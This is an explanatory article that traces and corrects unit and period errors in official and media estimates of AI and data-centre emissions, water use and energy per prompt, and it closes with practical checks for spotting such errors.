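### Grams per kilowatt-hour

Carbon Brief's main check needs only the annex's own numbers and an assumption about how hard the machines work. In the high-demand scenario, AI needs 11.2 gigawatts of computing in 2035. At 90% load:

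11.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 88,300 GWh, or 88.3 TWh

0.142 million tonnes ÷ 88.3 TWh = 1.6 grams per kilowatt-hour

The government's 2030 target is for the grid to emit less than 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 50 grams, the same electricity would produce 4.4 million tonnes, 31 times DSIT's figure. Yet DSIT's figure was the top of its range and came from a scenario with "pessimistic" progress on cleaning up the grid.

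A load of 90% may be too high. According to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centres, which use about 2.5% of its electricity. Average national demand was about 37 gigawatts in 2025, so the data centres draw about 0.93 gigawatts, or 46% of their capacity. At that load, DSIT's figure implies about 3 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.6. For the figure to reach 50 grams, the AI data centres of 2035 would have to run for only 11 days a year.

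Other comparisons also suggest that DSIT's figures were too low. The 88.3 TWh is about 27% of the electricity Britain uses now, but DSIT attributed less than a two-thousandth of national emissions to AI. Gabbatiss noted that individual planning applications also cast doubt on the forecast. The developer's estimate for one site, at Cambois, was 30% higher than DSIT's highest figure for all the AI computing in the country.

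DSIT's household comparison could not reveal the error because the department had correctly converted a total that was already wrong. Dividing 0.142 million tonnes by 23,600 households gives 6 tonnes per household, which is reasonable.

The corrected total passes a similar check. In the annex's middle scenario, AI uses roughly 370 TWh from 2025 to 2035 at 90% load, using the annex's assumption that other computing grows by 6% a year. Dividing 34 to 123 million tonnes by that electricity gives 92 to 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. The real range should be narrower, because the low total goes with low demand and the high total with high demand. The totals also include emissions from making the hardware and buildings. These rates are believable, since British electricity now produces about 218 grams per kilowatt-hour and the grid is still getting cleaner.

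### A possible explanation for the factor of 100

A chart in the first version suggests that whoever wrote the text may have mistaken a figure in thousands of tonnes for one in tonnes. The chart's vertical axis is labelled "Thousands CO2" and runs up to 160,000. If the unit is thousands of tonnes, a bar at 142,000 represents 142 million tonnes, but the text gives 0.142 million tonnes, which is 142,000 tonnes.

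Multiplying the first range by 1,000 gives 25 to 142 million tonnes, close to the corrected range of 34 to 123 million. The corrected range covers ten years, and the chart probably did too, because its title gives the period as 2025 to 2035 and the text describes the next chart, on water, as cumulative.

On this reading, DSIT made two mistakes that partly offset each other. The wrong unit made the total a thousand times too low. Presenting a ten-year total as the emissions of one year then made it about ten times too high for a single year. The net error is a factor of 100:

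142 million tonnes ÷ 10 years = 14.2 million tonnes a year

14.2 million ÷ 0.142 million = 100

The percentage in the first version supports the second step. The corrected shares imply that Britain will emit about 3,600 million tonnes over the ten years, or 360 million a year. The original 0.142 million tonnes is 0.04% of one year's emissions and 0.004% of ten years', so "below 0.05%" seems to be a comparison with a single year.

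All of this is inferred from the published documents. The axis label could be wrong, and DSIT changed its scenarios between the two versions, so the match between the ranges may be partly coincidence.

In *The Government got data centre emissions wrong*, O'Brien, who edits the trade magazine Data Centre Review, suggests instead that officials may have assumed the grid would become clean fast enough to absorb the new demand. That could explain a low figure at the bottom of the range, but not 1.6 grams per kilowatt-hour in the scenario where the grid cleans up slowly.

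### Comparing one year with ten

Dividing the new figures by the old ones compares ten years of emissions with one:

upper figures: 123 ÷ 0.142 = 866

lower figures: 34 ÷ 0.025 = 1,360, or 136,000%

Both results are about ten times too high. Using yearly averages for the new forecast gives:

upper figures: 12.3 ÷ 0.142 = 87

lower figures: 3.4 ÷ 0.025 = 136

These ratios are approximate. Counting both 2025 and 2035 makes the period eleven years, which would lower the ratios to 79 and 124. The average over the decade may also differ from the value for 2035, the year in the original forecast, because DSIT expects AI's emissions to be falling by then as the grid gets cleaner.

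The shares of national emissions are easier to compare, because each is AI's emissions divided by the country's over what appears to be the same period. The upper estimate of the share rose from below 0.05% to 3.4%, at least a 68-fold increase.

Most coverage gave roughly the right factor, but some presented the numbers in a way that would lead readers to the wrong one. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) explained that the old figures appeared to be annual and the new ones covered ten years, and so put the increase at around 100 times. The Guardian report also described the old figure as a maximum for a single year. Its "factor of more than 100" fits the lower figures but not the 123 million tonnes it led with, which, averaged over ten years, is 87 times the old maximum.

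The Muslim News' *AI carbon shock* reported an increase of more than 100 times, but it set the two forecasts side by side under the label "MtCO₂ by 2035". Dividing the new upper figure by the old one, which the article printed as 0.143, gives 860. The summary in the OECD's incident monitor also had "over 100-fold" in its headline, but its own figures give a ratio of 866.

### The gas scenarios

Carbon Brief's headline, "hundreds of times" higher, does not refer to DSIT's correction, which came a month later. It comes from scenarios in which gas power stations supply a large part of the electricity:

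emissions = electricity × share from gas × 400 grams per kilowatt-hour

The table applies this formula at 90% load, counting the rest of the electricity as free of emissions. The larger capacity is Britain's existing 1.8 gigawatts plus 20 gigawatts of planned projects that, according to the energy regulator Ofgem, have secured financial commitment.

| Share from gas | 11.2 GW, AI only | Compared with DSIT's 0.142 million tonnes | 21.8 GW, all data centres |
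|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 million tonnes a year | 12 times | 3.4 million tonnes a year |
| 12.5% | 4.4 million | 31 times | 8.6 million |
| 95% | 34 million | 236 times | 65 million |

The middle row corresponds to the government's target of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. The top row is close to its plan for clean sources to produce at least 95% of Britain's electricity by 2030. DSIT's first forecast was therefore at least ten times too low even if the government's energy policy succeeds. The forecast was "hundreds of times" too low only if data centres run mostly on gas.

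O'Brien accepts that the official figures were far too low but objects to the analysis Carbon Brief based on them. He calls the gas scenarios a fair stress test but notes that they are not forecasts of the most likely outcome. He also objects to comparing DSIT's 11.2 gigawatts, which covers only AI, with Ofgem's 20 gigawatts, which covers all data centres. Gabbatiss had himself warned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

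O'Brien's third point is that backup generators rarely run. This is true, but Carbon Brief's calculation concerns the main electricity supply, so it does not depend on them. The assumed load matters more, because every emissions figure in the table would fall by about half if data centres kept running at 46% of capacity.

Some use of gas has become more likely since that exchange. Clark and colleagues explain that, under a policy published in October 2026, data centres that the government considers "exceptionally strategic" may generate their own power, including with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. The BBC found four large planned data centres that were already considering gas. Together they would emit more carbon dioxide than Manchester, Liverpool and Southampton combined, according to *AI data centres could undermine UK's emissions goals* (Mortimer and Goldberg, 2026).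 These four sites make it harder to assume that the sector will use no gas, though they do not show that most of it will run on gas.

An estimate from the London School of Economics falls between the extremes. In their *Submission to the UK government consultation*, Matikainen and Chanda (2026) estimate the emissions of British data centres in 2035 at 6 to 37 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, with a central case of about 12 million. They assume that about 30% of data-centre capacity has its own power supply and, in the central case, that gas provides half of that supply.

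Matikainen and Chanda's central figure almost equals 12.3 million tonnes, the yearly average at the top of DSIT's corrected range. The two figures cover different things, since DSIT's includes only AI and is averaged over a decade. But Matikainen and Chanda describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the figures agree at that level of precision.

Their submission also uses the wrong denominator for a percentage. They write that 10 gigawatts of new data centres would raise "data centres' annual electricity demand" by 25%, but adding 10 gigawatts to the present 2 would multiply the sector's capacity by six. At 90% load, the new centres would use 79 TWh a year, which is 24% of the country's electricity use, so the 25% probably refers to national demand.

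### The water forecast

In the first version of the annex, the water forecast contradicted the sentence before it. DSIT said that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water a year worldwide by 2027, then said that cumulative water use could reach 1.6 trillion cubic metres by 2035. That total averages 160 billion a year, or 24 to 38 times the worldwide figure. The forecast did not name the UK, but it came from the same model as the British emissions figures.

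In April 2026 DSIT removed the worldwide figure and changed the forecast. The annex now gives 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres a year for AI in the UK in 2035, an impossible amount for one British industry.

Water UK's household comparison, quoted earlier, works out at 330 litres per home per day. For about 28 million homes:

28 million × 330 litres × 365 days = 3.4 billion cubic metres a year

Even if businesses, farms and leaks tripled that, British water use would be about 10 billion cubic metres. DSIT's forecast for AI alone is 10 to 50 times as much. The top of that range is well above the roughly 290 billion cubic metres of rain that falls on the UK in a year.

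Dividing the water by the electricity shows how large the error is likely to be. The calculation pairs the lower figure with the annex's low demand for AI, 5.0 gigawatts, and the upper figure with its high demand, both at 90% load:

100 trillion litres ÷ 39.4 billion kWh = 2,500 litres per kilowatt-hour

500 trillion litres ÷ 88.3 billion kWh = 5,700 litres per kilowatt-hour

Li and colleagues' averages for Microsoft's American data centres come to 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, including the water used at power stations. DSIT's rates are 600 to 1,300 times as high. If the forecast should be 0.1 to 0.5 trillion litres, the rates become 2.5 and 5.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, one below the American average and one above it.

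The first version fits the same explanation. Divided by the middle scenario's 370 TWh, 1.6 trillion cubic metres is 4,300 litres per kilowatt-hour, while 1.6 trillion litres is 4.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. DSIT therefore probably meant litres in both versions, but it has not confirmed this. The error at Cerrillos involved the same two units, but in DSIT's case the confusion would have made the figure a thousand times too large.

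Even in litres, the forecast looks high for Britain. According to Water UK, the country's data centres use an average of 6.6 million litres of water a day, or about 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. DSIT attributes most of the forecast water use to cooling at the data centres, but 2.5 to 5.7 litres per kilowatt-hour would be about 8 to 19 times the present rate.

The period may also be wrong. The text gives the range as annual, but the chart it refers to is titled "Cumulative Water Use". As a ten-year total in litres, the range would be 0.3 to 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour in the middle scenario. This fits British practice better, though the annual reading is closer to DSIT's first forecast. If the unit were cubic metres, even the ten-year total would imply at least 270 litres per kilowatt-hour.

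The impossible water figure reached the press along with the corrected emissions forecast. *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026, E&E News) reported that the water forecast had risen "from 1 trillion cubic meters in 2035 to between 0.1–0.5 trillion" a year over the decade. If both figures were annual, this would be a decrease. The original was a cumulative total of 1.1 to 1.9 trillion, and the new range applies to 2035 rather than to every year of the decade.

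DSIT repeated the range in its list of changes, which it updated on 23 April. It does not appear to have corrected the water forecast since.

### Smaller slips that survived the correction

Both versions of the annex also misstate an IEA forecast. DSIT writes that "AI-optimised data centres" will use more than 945 TWh worldwide by 2030, more than Japan uses now. The IEA's figure was around 945 TWh for all data centres, including those that store files, host websites and run business software. The agency expected electricity use by AI-optimised centres, the fastest-growing part of this total, to more than quadruple by 2030.

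The annex's summary also states that energy use per ChatGPT prompt "has fallen by a factor of 10 since 2023", and cites Epoch AI. Epoch AI had compared its own estimate of 0.3 Wh with the older estimate of 3 Wh, which it considered too high. The summary wrongly presents the difference between these estimates as a measured fall in energy use.

The energy used per prompt probably did fall, by a factor of almost four if a prompt used about 1.1 Wh in early 2023, as Epoch AI's method suggests. DSIT mentions the tenfold figure just before its emissions forecast, as a reason why more efficient technology would partly offset rising demand. It does not list the figure among the inputs to its environmental model, so there is no sign that this error made the first forecast too low.

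DSIT used AI tools for another part of the annex, a rapid review of evidence on hardware, data centres and their uses. Staff put the same questions, including some about future demand for energy and water, to Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and EPPI Reviewer, then cross-referenced and merged the answers. But the emissions and water forecasts came from the separate environmental model, and neither version contains evidence that the AI tools caused any of these errors.

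## How do wrong figures reach newspapers and official advice, and do corrections follow them?

In April 2026, DSIT deleted one water figure from its annex, an estimate that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres (1.1 to 1.7 trillion US gallons) of water a year worldwide by 2027. The estimate came from Shaolei Ren's group and covers water for cooling data centres and for generating their electricity.

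Hao used the projection in *Empire of AI*. It also appears in *Water use in AI and Data Centres* (Kenny, 2025), a report for the Government Digital Sustainability Alliance (GDSA), which brings together British officials, the government's technology suppliers, academics and charities. *AI's thirst for water* (Kis, Lunj and Kenny, 2025), a post on a government blog, summarised the report that September.

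| Document | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ren's group | withdrawal of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027 | |
| *Empire of AI*, first version | AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons | withdrawal becomes consumption |
| Kenny | 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, half of Britain's "annual water consumption" | Britain's withdrawal becomes consumption |
| Kis and colleagues | an increase "from 1.1bn to 6.6bn cubic metres" | the lower end falls, and a range becomes a rise |

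Hao's use of "consume" made the figure too high by about an order of magnitude. At the US rates given earlier, each kilowatt-hour used by the servers requires the withdrawal of about 52 litres of water but consumes only about 4.2, because many power stations return most of the water they take. The ratio of about 12 will differ in other countries. When Hao corrected the Cerrillos comparison in December 2025, she also changed "consume" to "use" and "fresh" to "predominantly fresh". Her new text compares the projection with half the water withdrawn in the UK each year, so both figures now measure withdrawal.

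Kenny copied the range correctly and called it a withdrawal. But he also cited an IEA estimate that the world's data centres consume over 560 billion litres of water a year, rising to as much as 1,200 billion litres (1.2 billion cubic metres) by 2030. A reader who overlooks the difference between withdrawal and consumption would conclude that AI alone will use 3.5 to 5.5 times as much water in 2027 as all data centres will use in 2030.

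The blog post credits the GDSA report with a figure of 1.1 billion cubic metres, which does not appear in the report. The number probably comes from the gallon version of the projection, since 1.1 trillion gallons is 4.2 billion cubic metres. If so, someone joined the bottom of the gallon range to the top of the cubic-metre range and changed "trillion" to "billion". The GDSA report gives no total in gallons, so any such mix-up must have happened elsewhere. The figure could also be a typing error. Kenny co-wrote both documents, and the post includes a diagram credited to "Li et al.", so the original range was available to check. A reader asked in the comments whether the figures were annual or monthly, but no reply appears there.

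The GDSA report contains a thousandfold error of its own. A table gives England's public water supply as 14,000 billion litres a day, with "14,000 Ml/d" in brackets. A megalitre (Ml) is a million litres, so the correct figure is 14 billion. The printed figure would amount to about a quarter of a million litres a day for each person in England. Two rows below, the table correctly describes a shortfall of 5 billion litres as over a third of the supply.

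### A shortfall without its condition

That shortfall is one of the GDSA report's main arguments. Kenny writes that England faces a deficit of nearly 5 billion litres of water a day by 2050. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Data dive* compared this figure with the water companies' long-term plans, which contain two forecasts.

| Forecast for England in 2049–50 | Supply minus demand |
|---|---|
| if the companies make no improvements | −4,948 million litres a day |
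| if they carry out their plans | +895 million litres a day |

The GDSA report gives only the first forecast and omits the condition attached to it. Computer Weekly accuses it of cherry-picking, which may be unfair. Kenny cites a House of Commons Library briefing and a BBC article for the figure, not the dataset, and the condition may already have been missing from what he read. Computer Weekly also used a version of the data updated in April 2026, the year after his report, and an earlier version may have shown a different surplus.

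The surplus exists only if the companies complete the improvements on time, and Kenny says their plans leave out the needs of data centres. That omission looks manageable nationally. Computer Weekly extrapolates that British data-centre capacity could reach 15 times its present level by 2046. If data centres' peak water demand grew in proportion from today's 14 million litres a day, it would reach 210 million, less than a quarter of the surplus.

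The location of new sites matters more than the national total. Computer Weekly mapped 119 planned data centres and found 70 of them in zones that would be short of water without improvements, including 24 in zones with a severe deficit. No region is in deficit if the improvements are made. The figures support a warning about shortages if the companies fall behind on those improvements, which is a narrower claim than the GDSA report makes.

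### The water needs of 1.3 billion people

On 3 June 2026 the United Nations University's water institute published a report on the carbon, water and land footprints of AI's electricity. The headline of its press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), announced that by 2030 "AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people". But the calculation in the report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, is for all data centres:

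945 billion kWh × 9.86 litres = 9.3 trillion litres

9.3 trillion litres ÷ (20 litres × 365 days) = 1.3 billion people

The electricity figure of 945 TWh is the IEA's 2030 forecast for all the world's data centres. DSIT wrongly assigned the same figure to AI-optimised data centres. Aczel and colleagues expect AI to account for 40% of it, or 378 TWh. AI's share of the water would then be 3.7 trillion litres, which they equate with the needs of more than 500 million people. The headline is therefore about 2.5 times too high by the report's own figures.

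The comparison also relies on the figure of 20 litres a day, a minimum for basic domestic needs. People with running water use far more. Residents of Cerrillos, for example, use about 160 litres a day each. The table shows how many people the same water would supply at each rate.

| Water in 2030 | At 20 litres a day | At 160 litres a day |
|---|---|---|
| all data centres, 9.3 trillion litres | 1.3 billion people | 160 million people |
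| AI alone, 3.7 trillion litres | 510 million people | 63 million people |

The largest number in the table is 20 times the smallest. A factor of 2.5 comes from the mistake about AI's share, and a factor of 8 comes from the choice of a daily amount of water. The report describes 20 litres as a minimum, and choosing it is not an error, but many readers will picture their own water use instead.

The rate of 9.86 litres per kilowatt-hour affects the result as much as either of these. It covers only the water footprint of generating electricity, although many readers will assume the total refers to cooling data centres. Adding on-site cooling at Google's rate would raise the total by about a tenth. The 9.86-litre rate is a world average, more than twice the 4.35 litres that the Berkeley laboratory gives for US electricity. Part of this difference is real, because the world relies more on hydropower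 than the United States does, and Aczel and colleagues put Brazil's hydropower-heavy grid at nearly three times the global average. Kaveh Madani, the institute's director and a co-author of the report, wrote or co-wrote all six works they cite for their footprint rates, so the citations are not an independent check, though the rates are not necessarily wrong.

Kenny quotes an IEA estimate of 1.2 trillion litres for 2030, about an eighth of the UN institute's total for the same sector. The IEA estimate works out at 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. Kenny does not explain which water the IEA counted, so readers cannot tell whether the two estimates disagree or measure different things.

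Scrimgeour (2026) objects in *Is the AI water panic real?*, an article for New Zealand's 1News, that a hydroelectric dam passes water through a turbine, after which people can use it again. That is true, but the UN institute's rate is far too low to include such water. Counting it raises US withdrawals to 386 litres per kilowatt-hour. A stronger objection would be that evaporation from reservoirs would mostly continue without the data centres. Scrimgeour is more convincing when he argues that water saved in a Swedish reservoir cannot help a household in sub-Saharan Africa, although the comparison does give a sense of scale.

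Scrimgeour, a researcher at the Maxim Institute, a public policy think tank, also gets the figure wrong in an article that argues against alarm over AI's water use. He pairs AI's 3.7 trillion litres with the 1.3 billion people, which would leave each person less than 8 litres a day. His mistake makes AI's water use look 2.5 times more alarming than the report does.

### How the UN figures changed in retelling

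The confusion between AI and all data centres began in the institute's own publicity. The first sentence of the press release attributes the 945 TWh to "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". This wording is ambiguous because most of the work in those data centres will still not be AI. The headline wrongly attributes all of their electricity use to AI. It also claims that AI's power use will be triple that of 650 million people in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. AI's own 378 TWh would be about 1.2 times what those countries use.

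Other writers also attributed figures for all data centres to AI. UN India's *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* equates "AI-related water consumption" with the needs of 1.3 billion people, and Futurism reported that AI would consume 9.3 trillion litres. The headline of legal scholar Turnbull-McRae's (2026) article, *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity*, gives AI the share for all data centres, although AI's own share would be about 1.2%. South Africa's Mail & Guardian avoided the mistake by giving the total for data centres first and then AI's 40% share.

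Some retellings introduced new errors. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, told readers that a question to ChatGPT uses two tablespoons of water and invited them to multiply that by 2.5 billion prompts a day. But two tablespoons, or 29 millilitres, is the report's figure for generating an image. Its figures for text work out to about 4 millilitres per prompt, a seventh as much.

Futurism also wrote that ChatGPT uses "383 GWh from answering billions of prompts per day". The 383 GWh is an annual total, so a reader who takes it as a daily one will overestimate the energy use by a factor of 365.

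The largest error made the land footprint too small. *UN reveals environmental costs of AI infrastructure*, an article in the building engineers' magazine CIBSE Journal, gives the footprint as "5,600m2" and says this is bigger than East Anglia. An area of 5,600 square metres is smaller than a football pitch. The report gives 14,500 square kilometres, or 5,600 square miles. Someone evidently converted the figure correctly and then abbreviated square miles as square metres, making the area 2.6 million times too small. The article also changes 945 terawatt-hours to "945 TW", which is an amount of power rather than energy.

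Some of these errors spread more easily than others. The wrong area does little harm because few readers will believe that a football pitch is larger than East Anglia. The error about 1.3 billion people can spread more easily because nothing in the sentence looks odd and it carries the name of the United Nations.

### What happens after a correction

The Guardian corrected an error of this kind after one email. An article had stated that data centres in Australia would "triple our consumption" of energy and water by 2030. The blogger bristoliver, in *Water torture*, followed the article's link and found the mistake in less than five minutes. Data centres would triple *their* consumption, from 5.5 billion litres of water in 2025 to 17 billion in 2030. Australia uses about 17,000 billion litres a year, so tripling the country's use would take another 34,000 billion. The data centres' increase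 is 11.5 billion, which means the wrong pronoun exaggerated it about 3,000 times.

The Times, by contrast, answered Full Fact's query about its peak-demand figures by pointing to an earlier article that was correct. That would not help someone who read only the later article.

Even a prominent correction does not reach every copy. Hao published hers on her website and sent new wording to her publisher, but hardbacks already sold still have the old text. Six months later, Scrimgeour wrote in his second paragraph that Hao "points out" in her book that a data centre in Chile was using 1,000 times as much water as the local town, and he added only near the end that the claim was wrong. He may have saved the correction for effect, but anyone who stopped reading halfway would have seen only the error.

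He also gets the correction slightly wrong, writing that Hao overstated the data centre's water use when the mistake was in the figure for the residents. The data centre used no water, because Google never built it.

Other figures outlast their corrections because the people who repeat them work from older documents. The UN institute's report includes a scenario in which every web search uses 3 Wh instead of 0.3, the old tenfold ratio, which raises the annual total from 1.5 to 15 TWh. Aczel and colleagues keep this ratio in the scenario, although their next paragraph cites newer estimates of 0.05 to 0.3 Wh for a standard language-model query. At the top of that range, the annual total would stay at 1.5 TWh.

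These cases are too few to show how often a correction reaches the people who saw the mistake, but they suggest that it helps when one identifiable author or editor can change the original. No single person can correct every version of a comparison that dozens of websites have rewritten.

### Why wrong figures spread

A vivid comparison can hide the assumption behind it. "The needs of 1.3 billion people" is easier to remember than 9.3 trillion litres, but it doesn't show the reader that each person is assumed to need 20 litres a day. Comparisons can also make a quantity look small. Scrimgeour describes AI's 3.7 trillion litres as little more than double what California uses to grow almonds. Full Fact quotes an Environment Agency estimate that the two-fifths of England's golf courses with their own water sources need about 24 million litres on a peak day, compared with 14 million for data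 centres. Both comparisons are informative, but neither helps a town decide whether it has enough water for another data centre.

People who cite a summary instead of the original paper miss whatever the summary left out. The reference list in Kenny's report contains news articles, law firms' web pages and trade magazines, but not the paper by Ren's group. One of the two sources he cites for the projection is a web page about the cooling system of a US laboratory's computing centre, which seems unlikely to contain a global forecast. His blog post then summarised the report. At each step, a writer could check the number against the previous version but was less likely to notice what it originally measured.

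Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to detect. Most large technology companies, as Kitson notes, disclose only their on-site water, and British planning applications often contain even less. Computer Weekly examined the ten largest planned data centres and found that only one, Elsham Tech Park in Lincolnshire, had published its expected water use with its application. The developer gave figures for three possible cooling systems:

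| Cooling at Elsham | Water a year |
|---|---|
| dry coolers, as planned | 14,416 cubic metres |
| adiabatic (evaporating water to help the coolers) | 465,416 cubic metres |
| fully evaporative | 2.017 million cubic metres |

The highest figure is 140 times the lowest for the same one-gigawatt site. An outsider who does not know the cooling system can therefore be wrong by two orders of magnitude even with correct arithmetic. Applying rates from older American sites to Britain is risky because, according to the engineering firm Arup, most British data centres already release their heat without evaporating water.

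Official figures can be too low when companies' use is hard to see. Irish Water estimated that Ireland's data centres took about 810 million litres from the public mains in 2021. But Dublin Inquirer's *Does Irish Water even know how much water data centres are using?* reports that Meta withdrew 928 million litres that year for its Clonee site alone, and that planning documents described the site as relying on mains water. That site apparently used about 15% more than the official estimate for the whole country.

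Interests on both sides affect which figures people publish and which they challenge. According to Computer Weekly's *TechUK report on datacentre water usage habits criticised*, the techUK survey that found most English data centres use little water relied on anonymous, self-reported data. In August 2025, Squirrell called the survey's authors "Big Tech PR men" in *The UK government's environment watchdog has endorsed a dodgy and misleading report*. His organisation, Foxglove, had just launched a legal challenge against a planned data centre, so it had an interest in the answer too.

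The survey's total of 1.88 million cubic metres a year is at least the right order of magnitude. Water UK's average of 6.6 million litres a day comes to 2.4 million cubic metres a year. Foxglove was not wrong about DSIT's emissions forecast either, despite its interest.

Companies also choose favourable baselines. QTS, the developer of the Cambois site, told Computer Weekly that its closed-loop cooling saved an estimated 28 billion litres of water worldwide in 2025 compared with evaporative cooling. That figure depends on how much water evaporative cooling would have used if QTS had installed it.

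Bristoliver attributes media errors about AI and water to bias, because they "only ever seem to go one way". Most of the well-known newspaper errors about water do exaggerate. But he admits that he was "primed to look for the problem", and people who look for exaggerations will mostly find those. Errors in the other direction include The Next Web's comparison with 3,500 homes, which made a data centre's demand look 2.6 times too small. Beyond newspaper coverage of water, DSIT's first emissions forecast was about a hundred times too low, and EPRI understated Google's electricity use by a factor of a thousand.

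### Misdirected concern and local shortages

Scrimgeour calls exaggerated claims about water a distraction from energy, electronic waste and other problems that need attention. By his figures, data centres account for 0.2% of water consumption in the United States, and by bristoliver's they will account for about 0.1% in Australia in 2030. People who believe that each prompt uses a bottle of water may avoid chatbots to save water, which would achieve almost nothing. Exaggeration can also weaken a good case, such as the GDSA report's call for compulsory reporting of water use. Computer Weekly supports that call, which does not depend on a national shortfall of 5 billion litres.

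The reply is that people depend on local water supplies, not on a national average. Aczel and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands, which used about 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought. Earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million litres, four to seven times too low, so farmers who opposed the site had reason to distrust the official numbers. A lower estimate for each prompt would not have changed how much water the site took.

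Hosseini (2026) writes in *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply* that the viral claims do not hold up, and that the important questions are where companies build, which water they use and how they report it.

A data centre can use little water over a year and still need more than the local network can supply. Amazon calculates that its planned site at Didcot, in Oxfordshire, will need evaporative cooling for only 96 hours a year. But in November 2025, Thames Water found that its existing network could not meet the site's needs, and the data centre will get its cooling water from a separate treatment plant.

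## Which checks catch these errors?

A reader with a calculator could have found most of the thousandfold errors described so far, and readers did find several of them. Other errors were discovered only when researchers obtained a developer's own records. The checks below are ordered from those that take a minute to those that need a power meter or a second team of analysts.

### Carrying the units through the sum

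Write the unit beside every number, multiply and divide the units along with the numbers, and see which unit is left. Zeke Hausfather's eight weeks of coding with Claude used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours over 1,138 prompts:

170 kWh ÷ 1,138 prompts = 0.149 kWh per prompt = 149 Wh per prompt

Fast Company's figure of 150 kilowatt-hours for one prompt was almost as much as the whole eight weeks.

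Checking a figure's denominator can catch some of these errors. AI Energy Score, a project that rates models by their measured energy use, gives its results per 1,000 queries. In the results that Luccioni and colleagues reprint, the language model Command-R Plus used 3,426 Wh per 1,000 queries, or 3.4 Wh per query. Anyone who copies the first number as a per-query figure overstates the energy use a thousandfold.

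This check misses the error when an input is already labelled with the wrong unit. In the Cerrillos comparison, both numbers were labelled as litres, so the units cancelled, but one number was actually in cubic metres.

### Dividing by people, kilowatt-hours or years

One check is to divide a total by the people, electricity or time it covers and compare the result with a familiar rate. These are some of the rates used in earlier sections.

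| Total | Divide by | Ordinary result |
|---|---|---|
| a city's household water | people and days | 170 to 180 litres in Chile |
| a data centre's on-site water | kilowatt-hours | 0.3 litres on average in Britain, 1.15 at Google |
| carbon dioxide from electricity | kilowatt-hours | 218 grams in Britain, 445 worldwide |
| a data centre's electricity | electricity used by its computers | 1.09 to 1.7 |

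Safia Kazi, writing for ISACA, advises readers to put large numbers into context. Her example is an estimate that a large data centre can use 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. Five million gallons is 18.9 million litres, so each resident would use between 380 and 1,900 litres a day. Americans use about 300 litres each at home. The comparison is therefore plausible for a town of 50,000, once shops and offices are included, but not for a town of 10,000.

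Dividing can also confirm a figure and show what it covers. DSIT and Kis and colleagues both write that training GPT-3 took about 700,000 litres of water. The training used 1,287 MWh:

700,000 litres ÷ 1,287,000 kWh = 0.54 litres per kilowatt-hour

This almost equals Li and colleagues' figure of 0.55 litres for cooling at Microsoft's US data centres. The total is therefore consistent with their method, but it leaves out the water used by power stations, which would raise it to about 5.4 million litres.

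Computers turn each kilowatt-hour of electricity into a kilowatt-hour of heat, which can evaporate at most about 1.5 litres of water. If DSIT's water forecast for 2035 should be in litres instead of cubic metres, its upper rate is 5.7 litres per kilowatt-hour. The department attributes most of the water to cooling, so more than half of that would have to evaporate on site, about twice the physical limit. This makes it more likely that the forecast range is a ten-year total in litres.

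A low water figure is harder to reject, because a data centre with dry coolers can evaporate almost nothing.

### Comparing with a known total

Comparing an estimate with the total it belongs to can catch these errors, because a part cannot be larger than the whole. For example, the low end of DSIT's range for AI water use is almost ten times the 10.4 billion cubic metres that people and businesses in England took from rivers, lakes and aquifers in 2018.

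The same check works for the newspaper claim that one Google search could power a low-energy bulb for an hour, which takes about 10 Wh. At 9 billion searches a day:

10 Wh × 9 billion × 365 = 33 TWh a year

Google's entire electricity use in 2021 was 18.3 TWh.

The known total may itself be wrong, and converting it to a figure per search can reveal the error. EPRI mistakenly gave Google's electricity use as 18,300 MWh. Dividing that by a year of searches gives 0.006 Wh per search, about 50 times less than Google's own figure of 0.3 Wh.

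### A ceiling for the average ChatGPT prompt

Multiplying a figure for one prompt by a company's daily prompts gives the electricity the figure implies. OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in mid-2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put the company's computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts for that year, which can stand in for measured electricity. For the old figure of 2.9 Wh:

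2.9 Wh × 2.5 billion ÷ 24 hours = 0.30 gigawatts

| Figure per prompt | Average power needed | Compared with 1.9 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 Wh (Altman) | 0.035 GW | 2% |
| 2.9 Wh (de Vries) | 0.30 GW | 16% |
| 40 Wh (upper estimate for GPT-5) | 4.2 GW | 2.2 times |
| 140 Wh (the email with GPT-4) | 14.6 GW | 7.7 times |

Working backwards gives the highest possible average:

1.9 GW × 24 hours ÷ 2.5 billion = 18 Wh

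If the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computers, a PUE of 1.2 would raise the ceiling to 22 Wh. Even at that ceiling, ChatGPT's average in 2025 could not have been 40 or 140 Wh.

The bound applies only to the average. A rare prompt can use 40 Wh, and the 140 Wh estimate was for one email to an older model in 2024. We also can't use the bound to tell whether 0.34 or 2.9 Wh is more accurate, because both are well below it. The same capacity also trains models, makes videos and serves other companies' software, and OpenAI does not publish how much goes to each use.

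A figure below the ceiling can still give too low a total, as Garland and Heneghan's model of universities showed. The 0.035 gigawatts in the top row is a fair estimate for ChatGPT only if Altman's "average" is a true mean that includes every model call.

### Tracing a figure to its first source

One check is to trace each citation back to a document that shows a measurement or a calculation, noting at every step the unit, the period and any condition, such as "at most" or "on a peak day". Full Fact found The Times' mistake by going back to Water UK's original statement, and Computer Weekly tested the claimed national water shortfall against the water companies' plans.

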